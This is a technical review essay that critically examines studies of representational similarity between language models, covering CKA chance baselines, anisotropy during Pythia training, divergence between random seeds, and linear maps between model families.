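On 200 inputs, two unrelated models with 4,096 effective dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.95 by chance. Real activations can't be that evenly spread, because both difficulty groups scored lower. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a better estimate of the chance value. It compared 14 models on 200 TruthfulQA prompts, using the last token at layer 18. Debiasing lowered the average score between unrelated models from 0.718 to 0.646. That drop implies a chance value of about 0.20 and roughly 50 effective dimensions, by the formula from the retest of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

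If the models in the reasoning study were similar (an inference, since Usama and Chang don't report participation ratios), chance would contribute the following.

| Models that solved the problem | Number of problems | CKA expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 201 | 0.20 |
| 10 to 14 | 224 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 24 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 90 | 0.36 |
| 13 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.91 |

The two large groups differ too little in size to explain the gap of 0.067 between hard and easy problems. The 23 extra easy problems could account for at most 0.03 of it, whatever the effective dimensions. A large difference in effective dimensions could explain the whole gap. If true similarity were equal in both groups and the activations had 50 effective dimensions on the easy problems, they would need about 200 on the hard ones.

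Neighbour overlap also suggests that the gap is real. It was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, while chance would give about 0.02 in either group. (The main text reports these figures for five neighbours and the appendix reports them for ten, so one label must be wrong.) The gap also appeared with SVCCA, with a Gaussian kernel and with three prompt formats. When Usama and Chang added two models with about 70 billion parameters, the gap was 0.062.

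The most convincing control uses four base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Their CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. The smaller group has the higher chance value, so group size should have narrowed the gap here. (Usama and Chang report a gap of 0.117, although these figures differ by 0.135.)

The results for single difficulty levels are much less reliable. CKA was 0.912 on the five problems that all 14 models solved, which is almost exactly what unrelated models with 50 effective dimensions would score on five problems. Usama and Chang describe the relationship between difficulty and CKA as U-shaped and suggest that these five problems are unusually typical. But the groups with the fewest problems are at the two ends of the difficulty scale, so chance alone would produce a U shape.

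### Mathematics and the other subjects

CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 on TruthfulQA, but by only 0.007 on HellaSwag. In mathematics, the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas science questions allow several lines of reasoning. They acknowledge that they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

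Group sizes could also explain the reversal. Each subject has 200 problems, but the paper doesn't report how many were hard or easy. If a subject had 20 hard problems and 120 easy ones, and the true similarity was 0.80 for both, then with 50 effective dimensions the measured similarity would be 0.94 for the hard problems and 0.86 for the easy ones. A subject with few easy problems would show the opposite. The reversal also appeared with neighbour overlap, but small groups inflate that measure too. By chance, sets of five neighbours would overlap by 0.26 on average among 20 problems and by 0.04 among 120.

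The same uncertainty affects a test of whether CKA is high simply because models agree on the answer. For each pair of models, Usama and Chang split the problems by whether the two gave the same answer. CKA was 0.906 when the answers matched and 0.951 when they differed, which seems to rule out agreement as the cause. However, the size of each set varied between pairs, and they don't report the sizes.

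Usama and Chang's proposed mechanism is that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which makes their activations less distinctive. In six models, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.48. But attention can also spread more widely over a longer text, and the paper reports no control for length.

### Why untrained models might look more similar

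Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 and trained models 0.612, which Usama and Chang take as evidence that training drives models apart. Tang and colleagues found the opposite with debiased CKA. They compared seven trained models on 200 TruthfulQA prompts, then replaced all the weights with random ones and repeated the comparison. The average score was 0.69 with trained weights and 0.46 with random ones.

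Training often concentrates variance in a few directions, which lowers the chance value of ordinary CKA and could therefore reverse the order. In an extreme case from *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 had a CKA of 0.81 to 0.82 with random weights and only 0.013 to 0.015 after training. Neighbour overlap rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low trained CKA to a few coordinates with very large values. The test set had only 24 pairs of words or concepts, so the untrained CKA is probably mostly chance. CKA can even make a trained and an untrained model seem nearly identical. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports a CKA of 0.98 between untrained GPT-2 Small blocks and trained GPT-2 Large blocks,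 which it attributes to the inner products of inputs with themselves.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the 0.864, though. If the true similarity of the untrained models were 0.46, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, they would need about 2,400 effective dimensions to reach that score on 800 problems, and several are narrower than that. Neighbour overlap, for which chance is below 0.01, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435).

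The wording of the problems is a likely source of the remaining similarity. An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, so the activation at the last token is close to a random mixture of everything in the text. Two problems that share many words will therefore have similar activations in any untrained model. The four benchmarks also differ in format and length, which would separate the problems into the same four clusters in every model. Tang and colleagues used a single benchmark, which may be why their untrained models were less similar. If this is right, the control measures similarity between the texts as well as similarity due to the transformer design. Computing debiased CKA within each benchmark would help separate the two effects.

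The embedding layer's CKA of 0.000 is also less informative than it seems. Usama and Chang attribute it to the models' different vocabularies, but ordinary CKA is slightly positive on average even for unrelated data. A score of 0.000 would make sense if every prompt ended with the same token, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. Each model's embeddings at that position would then be identical across prompts, and subtracting their mean would leave only zeros.

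### Layers before and after correctness becomes predictable

Usama and Chang trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and split each model at the first layer where the probe beat chance. CKA between models was 0.875 for the layers before this point and 0.274 for those after. It dropped by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

The paper calls this a generation gap, but every activation comes from the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything. The low score also conflicts with the paper's CKA of 0.944 in middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. The dividing layer differs from model to model, so the later score may be low because it compares layers at different depths.

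A fall in similarity near the end of the network is still plausible, since the four-family experiment also found one. But many outlier dimensions appear only in the last layer, where they can dominate CKA. Wolfram and Schein found that neighbour overlap between the best-matching layers stayed about the same throughout the network. Usama and Chang don't report neighbour overlap for this comparison.

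### Is the shared information used?

A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66 per cent of the time when Usama and Chang applied it to another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9 per cent of the time, so the improvement is only about three points. The models have different widths, and Usama and Chang don't explain how they applied a probe for one model to the activations of another.

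Even this small improvement might not reflect information about particular answers. If models do better on science than on mathematics, a probe that detects the subject will predict correctness better than a constant guess. A baseline that uses only the benchmark each problem came from would test this. Kim and Lee (2026) take a more direct approach in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*. For each of 50 models, they find the few directions that best separate correct from incorrect answers on a benchmark, then compare these directions across models and tasks.

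Usama and Chang also removed the directions that their probe used and checked whether the models' answers changed. On the problems that all 14 models had solved, only 1.5 per cent of answers changed. There were five such problems, and so at most 70 answers, which means that probably one answer changed. On problems that at least ten models had solved, the rate was 5.5 per cent. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

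This doesn't show that the shared activations in general are unimportant. A direction that predicts success may only reflect how difficult a problem looks, and a model can find the answer without that information. The paper reports no comparison with removing random directions, so it's unclear whether 5.5 per cent is a small effect or none.

### Similar outputs with different activations

If two models always made the same predictions, would their activations have to match? For the last layer, there is a mathematical answer. Let $f(x)$ be the final activation for text $x$ and $g(y)$ the unembedding vector for token $y$. The model's probabilities satisfy

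$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big),$$

where $y_0$ is any reference token. Choose as many other tokens as there are coordinates, and let the columns of $L$ be their differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$. If a second model of the same width, with activations $f'$ and matrix $L'$, gives exactly the same probabilities, then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$ for every text. As long as $L$ is invertible,

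$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top}L'^{\top}.$$

This is called an identifiability result because the outputs determine the activations up to a linear map. If the activations also span the whole space, the map is invertible. It can still stretch some directions, so identical predictions don't guarantee a CKA of 1. In most current models, however, normalisation restricts the map to little more than a rotation.

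Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations. The paper measures the difference between two models' predictions with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between their probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. The proof constructs two models that always agree on the most likely label but arrange the labels differently in space. Lengthening the unembedding vectors makes both models more confident, until nearly all the probability is on that label. The models still disagree about which of the other labels is more likely, but those labels now have almost no weight in the KL divergence.

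In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18. KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the activations stayed at or below 0.001. Language models could also have similar output distributions but dissimilar activations, because only a few next tokens are plausible in most contexts.

It's less clear how often training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers whose last layer had only two coordinates. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The networks had nearly equal test losses and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55, so they performed similarly with different activations. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the predictions were not nearly identical.

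Models with close output probabilities also have similar activations if closeness is measured with a stricter distance, which also counts differences between unlikely labels. Roughly, this distance divides the log-probabilities by how much they vary, subtracts one model's values from the other's, and takes the largest remaining spread over labels and inputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, their measure of dissimilarity between the models' activations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the width. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates, this bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0001. In small synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to each other in both output distance and activation dissimilarity, even where the bound was too weak to be informative.

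A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler condition. A model's logits are the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before it converts them into probabilities. A small average squared difference between two models' centred logits guarantees a high mean canonical correlation. A small KL divergence can guarantee this too, but only if every label has a probability of at least some $\tau$, and then

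$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 0.00001. A KL divergence of 0.001 would therefore guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 53,000, a bound too loose to be useful in practice.

This matters for distillation, which usually minimises KL divergence. In the follow-up's experiments on synthetic data and images, matching the logits instead preserved more of the larger model's linear structure. A shared teacher therefore doesn't by itself explain why the two small Llama models in the four-family experiment were so similar, so shared starting weights are a more likely cause.

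Models with similar activations don't always make similar predictions either. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* found this in transformers of different sizes and random initialisations, trained on an artificial hierarchical language. CKA can miss differences that affect predictions, because a prediction can depend on a direction with little variance.

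### Testing the measures on known differences

The ReSi benchmark tests how well similarity measures detect known differences between models. For two of its six tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, and checked whether pairs with less similar activations also differed more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three others test whether a measure can identify which models had the same kind of training. The training sets differed in how many labels were random, how often an artificial clue revealed the label, or how much the inputs were altered. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

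The table gives results for BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The prediction and layer columns are rank correlations. The other columns measure how well the scores separated the groups of models, where 1 means perfect separation.

| Measure | Differences in predictions | Random labels | Artificial clues | Altered inputs | Distance between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
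| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Similarity in activations was thus only moderately correlated with similarity in predictions. None of these five measures correlated significantly with differences in accuracy. CKA worked better than neighbour overlap for identifying models trained on random labels, but worse for identifying those that relied on artificial clues.

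Across all the language tests, CKA had the best median rank of the 24 measures, but it ranked eighth for image models and eleventh for models of graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure, for language models. This recommendation doesn't necessarily extend to the 16-model study, where both the widths of the models and the number of problems varied. The benchmark compares models of the same design on the same texts, so chance values probably vary little from pair to pair.

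## Similarity and anisotropy over the course of training

Apart from the untrained controls in the study of reasoning problems, nearly all the models compared so far had finished training. Researchers need checkpoints from during training to find out when anisotropy and similarity develop, but most developers don't release them. The main exception is the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI, whose models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

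All Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Every run has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differ only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and how documents are shuffled into batches.

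### Word frequency and the shared offset

In the word-frequency account of anisotropy, the push that makes the vectors of rare tokens drift together comes from the loss function. If $h$ is the final activation, $p_i$ the predicted probability of token $i$ and $t_i$ its target, a step of gradient descent changes the token's output vector $w_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t_i - p_i)\,h,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. A rare token almost always has a target of 0, so nearly every step moves its vector slightly away from the current activation. If the activations share an offset, these small moves point in similar directions and add up. Many models also use the output vectors as input embeddings, which carries the drift into the activations.

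In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving incorrect tokens small positive targets. They took a share of the target from the correct token and distributed it mainly among tokens used as the same parts of speech. A rare verb then gets a small pull towards the context whenever another verb is correct. They trained an eight-layer RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, on about 10 million tokens. They measured the random-pair cosine at eight checkpoints and averaged it over the layers.

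With ordinary training, the cosine fell at first, rose suddenly, then fell slowly to 0.513. Syntactic smoothing made the sudden rise smaller and lowered the final value to between 0.310 and 0.399. Ordinary label smoothing, which spreads part of the target probability evenly over all tokens, gave about 0.40. Much of the reduction therefore doesn't depend on grammar. These results are good causal evidence that the targets for incorrect tokens contribute to the offset, at least in a small model that predicts masked words.

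The link to word frequency is weaker. The researchers measured frequency bias as how much more often a model picks the grammatical sentence of a pair when that sentence also has the more common words. Frequency bias correlated with random-pair cosine at 0.73 across checkpoints from the second half of training. But many of these checkpoints come from the same runs, and the unsmoothed model had the highest final value of both. For the seven smoothed models at the end of training, the published values give a correlation of only about 0.16. The model with the lowest cosine still had a bias of 5.2 percentage points, while another with a cosine of 0.338 had almost none. Smoothing reduces both, but it's not clear that either depends on the other.

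### Gradients along the main directions

Bernas and colleagues (ICML 2026) picture language as a thin curved sheet inside the activation space. Near any point the sheet is almost flat, and at a small distance $t$ from the point it has curved away from the flat plane by an amount proportional to $t^2$. The vectors of frequent tokens stay at small $t$, so they vary mostly along the flat directions. Updates to a layer's weights are then smaller in the curved directions by a factor of about $t$. Each update also makes the model rely more on the flat directions, which strengthens the next update along them.

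To test this, Bernas and colleagues used checkpoints from the first and last 30 per cent of training for ten models, including three from the Pythia family. They found the directions in which early activations varied most, then compared the gradient along these with the gradient along the same number of perpendicular directions. In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the squared gradient per dimension was 59 times as large along the main directions as along the perpendicular ones early in training, and 22 times as large late in training. They conclude that anisotropy forms mostly in the early phase, although in the middle layer of ModernCamemBERT the ratio rose from 66 to 337.

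The test measures anisotropy in gradients rather than in activations, and it partly builds in its own result. The gradient matrix they use is

$$B = \sum_j \delta_j\,(x_j - \mu)^\top,$$

where $x_j$ is an input activation, $\mu$ the mean activation and $\delta_j$ the error signal at the layer's output. Directions in which the activations vary a lot therefore get large gradients almost automatically, whether or not the activations lie on a curved sheet. The results do support the idea of feedback, in which directions that already have high variance attract more of the learning. They don't test whether curvature or word frequency started the process.

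### Expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the spread of activations changes during training, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025). They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and computed RankMe from the variances of the last token's activation in the last layer. They also fitted the rate at which variance declines from the strongest direction to the weakest.

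RankMe changed in three phases while the training loss fell almost steadily:

1. It dropped quickly as the learning rate was still rising, a period of about 1,400 steps in Pythia.
2. It then grew two- to threefold. During this expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
3. Finally it fell again, as variance became concentrated in the strongest directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during this compression.

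The later phases don't begin at a fixed step. OLMo-2 7B seemed to go through further expansion and compression later in its 4-trillion-token training run.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small model with linear activations and a linear classifier, using some classes that were much more common than others and fewer coordinates than classes. If either condition was missing, the effective rank only rose and levelled off. Common classes separated first, and rare classes separated later, when they had to share directions already in use. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and vocabularies are much larger than activation widths. Word frequency could therefore cause anisotropy in a second way, by affecting the spread of activations rather than their offset.

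The mathematical part of their explanation is incomplete. They prove that each singular value $\sigma_i$ of the activations changes at a rate

$$|\dot\sigma_i| = \eta\,|g_i|\,\sigma_i,$$

where $g_i$ depends on the current prediction errors. Large singular values therefore tend to change faster in absolute terms. But if $g_i$ were equal for all of them, they would all grow by the same percentage and RankMe would stay the same. Compression requires faster percentage growth in the dominant directions. That happened in their simulation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

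The strongest directions in a model's activations may contribute little to its performance. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten directions of Pythia 1B's activations, accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 83.8 to 22.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the top directions instead had little effect. CKA gives these directions the most weight, so a change in CKA during training may have little to do with what the model has learnt.

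Post-training also changes the geometry. In an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, RankMe rose during training on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The tuning method can therefore make a comparison between two instruction-tuned models differ from one between their base models.

### Comparing a checkpoint with the finished model

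Researchers have tracked similarity during training in three comparisons. Two use activations and one uses only outputs, so the similarity they measure may not change at the same points in training.

| Comparison | What the researchers compared | Measure | Pythia sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and its own final state | Activations: attention and feed-forward outputs | Linear CKA | 70M to 2.8B |
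| Runs with different seeds | Output probabilities | KL divergence | 14M to 410M |
| Pythia checkpoints and finished Mamba | Activations: residual stream | Whitened CKA and neighbour overlap | 1.4B |

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compared layers during training with their final state, using what each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the residual stream rather than the stream itself. After 20 per cent of training, or about 29,000 steps, the average CKA with the final state was 0.8 for the feed-forward outputs of the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for its attention outputs. For the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, the average was about 0.5. Early layers settled first at every size. The larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers also settled early, whereas many layers of the smaller models reached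 their final state only near the end of training.

These scores have to reach 1 because the last checkpoint is the reference. They measure how quickly a model approaches its final state, and a falling learning rate slows all change near the end. Chance probably has little influence, since the texts came from a training batch of about two million tokens. Massive activations are a more serious concern. If they appeared early in training and stayed at the same tokens, affected layers would score high even if their other values were still changing.

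Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery also found that layers whose weights kept a high effective rank tended to settle earlier. Treating each as a yes-or-no property, the correlation between them fell from 1.00 in the smallest model to 0.73 in the largest for attention, and from 0.63 to 0.11 for feed-forward parts. They don't claim that high rank causes early settling.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model's fast convergence may not be typical of large models. This version was trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, and Brown and colleagues singled it out in 2023 for its unusual middle layers. Its first block of similar layers had two layers instead of three, so it differed from the rest of the family very early in the network. Some of its design choices also broke the family's usual scaling pattern. Results for the larger Pythia models would be more convincing.

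Jalouzot and colleagues suspected that a corrupted checkpoint or failed training caused this anomaly. If only the final file were corrupted, earlier checkpoints should not resemble it. But the checkpoint 20 per cent of the way through training had a CKA of 0.7 to 0.8 with it, so an unusual design or a problem early in training is more likely. Comparing this model with its 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter relatives at each step would show when it began to differ from them.

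### Runs that differ only in their seed

Two training runs with different seeds can reach the same loss but make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures this difference as the average KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities. It uses five seeds for each PolyPythias size and 4,662 token positions from the Pile's validation set.

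| Training steps | Tokens seen by the end | Difference between seeds | Typical predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 34 million | Nearly constant | Almost uniform over the vocabulary |
| 16 to 256 | 0.5 billion | Falls sharply | Overall word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | 4.2 billion | Rises sharply | Beginning to depend on context |
| 2,000 to 128,000 | 268 billion | Falls slowly in larger models | Increasing use of longer context |

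The models are most alike when they have learnt word frequencies and little else. They then move apart as they learn to use context, although the loss keeps falling. For example, suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and each model at first gives both a probability of 0.05. Later, one model gives them 0.6 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Both models predict the text much better than before, but the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to about 0.44 nats.

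Larger models returned to agreement faster after step 2,000. The return began at about the same time as induction heads appeared. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincide.

The smallest models never reconverged and finished with about the same divergence as they had at the start. They may still have learnt something in common, because untrained models all predict nearly uniform probabilities and so agree without having learnt anything. The same caution applies to rare tokens, for which the seeds ended further apart than they began. Predictions of frequent tokens and function words were much more consistent.

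Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar sequence in answers to multiple-choice questions. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds, measured so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They also identified two unusual runs among the 410-million-parameter models, seeds 3 and 4, whose loss jumped suddenly. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, so four of the ten pairs at their largest model size include it. Reconvergence at that size might look stronger without that seed.

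None of this shows whether the activations also diverge. Van der Wal and colleagues say that token representations remain similar across seeds, but their test doesn't compare the activations of different seeds directly. They trained probes for seven tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and measured the angle between probes from successive checkpoints of the same run. The angle increased until step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then fell to about 20 degrees. All the seeds followed a similar curve. Two runs could change at the same rate and still arrive at different geometries, so a direct test would need to measure debiased CKA or neighbour overlap between seeds at every checkpoint.

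### Pythia checkpoints and a finished Mamba

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, September 2026) makes a more demanding comparison, between two models with the same tokenizer but different architectures, Pythia 1.4B and Mamba 1.4B. Only Pythia had intermediate checkpoints available, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared each of them with the finished Mamba.

The fully trained models differ greatly in how evenly their activations spread. On about 500,000 tokens of educational web text, Mamba's residual stream had a higher IsoScore than Pythia's and a much smaller share of variance in the first principal direction. In Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, this share rose at each attention layer and declined over the following Mamba layers. This is further evidence that attention contributes to uneven spread. Wagh and Singh found a large offset in a smaller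 Mamba, which is compatible with these results because an offset is a different property and they measured the model's internal state rather than the residual stream.

To prevent Pythia's dominant direction from determining the CKA score, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz first whitened both sets of activations:

$$\tilde X = X\Sigma_X^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde Y = Y\Sigma_Y^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the covariances. This gives every direction the same variance. For two models of equal width, the resulting CKA is the mean squared canonical correlation, provided the same tokens serve for whitening and for comparison. It therefore ignores stretching, as CCA does. With 2,048 coordinates and 10,000 tokens, its chance value is also about 0.20. Scores on texts about a single type of fact, such as people's occupations, were higher than on general text. Part of this difference may be chance,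 because the sets for single types of fact were probably much smaller.

On general text, Pythia's whitened CKA and neighbour overlap with Mamba had reached about their final levels by step 5,000, or 3.5 per cent of training. Chance can't explain this timing, because whitening makes the chance value the same at every checkpoint. At step 5,000, Pythia was also about as similar to the finished Mamba as to its own finished version. The neighbour result is more reliable because its chance value is only 0.001.

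Pythia's overall geometry took longer to settle. Its IsoScore and the share of variance along its first direction moved steadily towards their final values and were nearly stable by step 36,000, about 25 per cent of the way through training. RankMe rose and then fell, consistent with the expansion and compression that Li and colleagues found.

Some of this early agreement may reflect wording rather than meaning, as in other token-by-token comparisons, because both models could quickly learn to group occurrences of the same word. The comparison also uses training checkpoints only from the other model, so we can't tell when Mamba reached this arrangement.

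### Does shorter training make models look less similar?

In the four-family experiment, the two cross-family pairs that included Pythia had a mean debiased CKA of about 0.05, half that of the other two pairs. Pythia was also trained on only 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Gemma 2 2B, up to 9 trillion for Llama 3.2 and up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, according to their developers. If models become more similar as they train, Pythia's shorter training might explain its low scores.

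The experiment offers little support for this explanation. Both Pythia models were paired with a Llama model, so the low mean could reflect something particular to Pythia and Llama. The difference also almost disappears when each model pair is scored by its most similar layer pair, since that score was about 0.2 for all four model pairs. For the explanation to hold, short training would have to reduce similarity across most layer pairs but hardly affect the best match.

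The checkpoint results are also evidence against a simple effect of training length. Pythia's local similarity to Mamba hardly grew between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens, a thirtyfold increase that is about the same as the ratio between Llama's and Pythia's training lengths. However, Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, and whitened CKA ignores the high-variance directions that dominate ordinary and debiased CKA. Those directions took longer to settle in Pythia, and OLMo-2 7B's geometry continued to change over trillions of tokens, so longer training could still affect the scores in the four-family experiment.

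In Murphy and Brostow's J-space comparison, the family with consistently low CKA was Gemma-3, not Pythia, which is further evidence against the explanation. Jalouzot and colleagues found that the amount of training data mattered less than release date, so the importance of release date doesn't clearly favour the explanation, even though newer models generally train on more tokens.

Too many other things differ between Pythia and the newer models to attribute the gap to training length:

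- **Age.** Pythia dates from 2023 and the others from 2024, and training methods changed in between.
- **Data.** Pythia trained only on the Pile, which also supplied the test texts. The others trained on newer and larger collections with more languages and code.
- **Tokenizer.** The suspected mismatch of text positions in the four-family experiment could vary in size from pair to pair.
- **Architecture.** Pythia uses a different form of normalisation and a different feed-forward design from the other three families.

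A test of training length would keep all of these fixed. The easiest version would use checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B or 7B, whose public runs extend to about 4 trillion tokens. A researcher could compare each of the checkpoints nearest to 300 billion, 1 trillion and 4 trillion tokens with the same finished Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, keeping the texts, character positions and relative depths the same. The researcher should report debiased CKA with and without tokens that have massive activations, and use neighbour overlap to check whether any change was local. If the mean CKA roughly doubled between the first checkpoint and the last, training length could account for a gap as large as Pythia's.

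An intermediate checkpoint at 300 billion tokens is not equivalent to a model whose whole schedule was planned for 300 billion, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. A stricter test would be to train separate models to each length, with a complete learning-rate schedule and several seeds for each, on samples from the same data mixture. Repeating a fixed set of texts in some of the longer runs would also separate the effect of more training steps from that of more varied data.

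## Linear maps between models of different families

A similarity score measures how alike two models' activations are, but not whether one model could use the other's. Researchers can test this by fitting a map from the first model's activations to the second's on the same texts, then checking on new texts whether the translated activations still work for a task such as predicting the next token. Applying probes across Gemma and Qwen was a small test of this kind, and the probes transferred weakly.

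### Fitting a map and judging the fit

Suppose both models have processed $n$ shared inputs, and their centred activations are the rows of $X$ and $Y$. Ridge regression chooses the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ small, mostly along directions in which the first model's activations hardly vary. Adding back the second model's mean completes the translation and makes the whole map affine. A stricter alternative allows only rotations and reflections. The best one is

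$$Q=UV^\top, \qquad\text{where } X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$$

is a singular value decomposition.

For two models of width 4,096, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, 4,096 for each output coordinate. With 4,000 inputs and no penalty, the map can therefore reproduce the fitting data exactly, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers usually judge the fit by $R^2$, the share of the second model's variance that the map predicts. For unrelated activations of width $d$, least squares without a penalty gives an average $R^2$ of $d/(n-1)$ on the $n$ inputs used to fit it, or 0.82 for these models with 5,000 inputs. On new inputs, the same map would score about −4.5, far worse than always predicting the mean.

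Even on new inputs, a high $R^2$ can be misleading. If $v_j$ is the variance of the second model's coordinate $j$, and $R_j^2$ is the score for that coordinate alone, then

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_j v_j R_j^2}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

If one direction holds 90 per cent of the variance, a map that predicts only that direction scores 0.90. Massive activations inflate the score further. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B estimate, a single first token accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation among 1,000 tokens, so a map that only distinguished first tokens from other tokens would score about 0.95.

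### Generating text through another model's output layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested the map by generating text through it rather than relying on $R^2$. They mapped a source model's final activation into a target model's coordinates, then used the target's unembedding matrix to choose the next token. They did this for 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, without changing either model's weights.

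Each map was fitted on 4,000 examples, either MMLU questions or instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, the MMLU questions gave about 1.55 million pairs of token activations, or roughly 400 for each coefficient of an output coordinate, so overfitting is not a serious concern. Gorbett and Jana also averaged the final activations over each of 2,000 texts and found a CKA above 0.5 for many pairs of models. They used ordinary CKA without a shuffled baseline, so it's unclear how much of the similarity is due to chance.

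The map and the unembedding matrix are both linear, so together they form a new output layer for the source model, which does all the earlier processing. Consistent with this, the combined model's accuracy on 100 MMLU questions depended mostly on the source model.

| Source | Target | Source alone | Target alone | Source through target's output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
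| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

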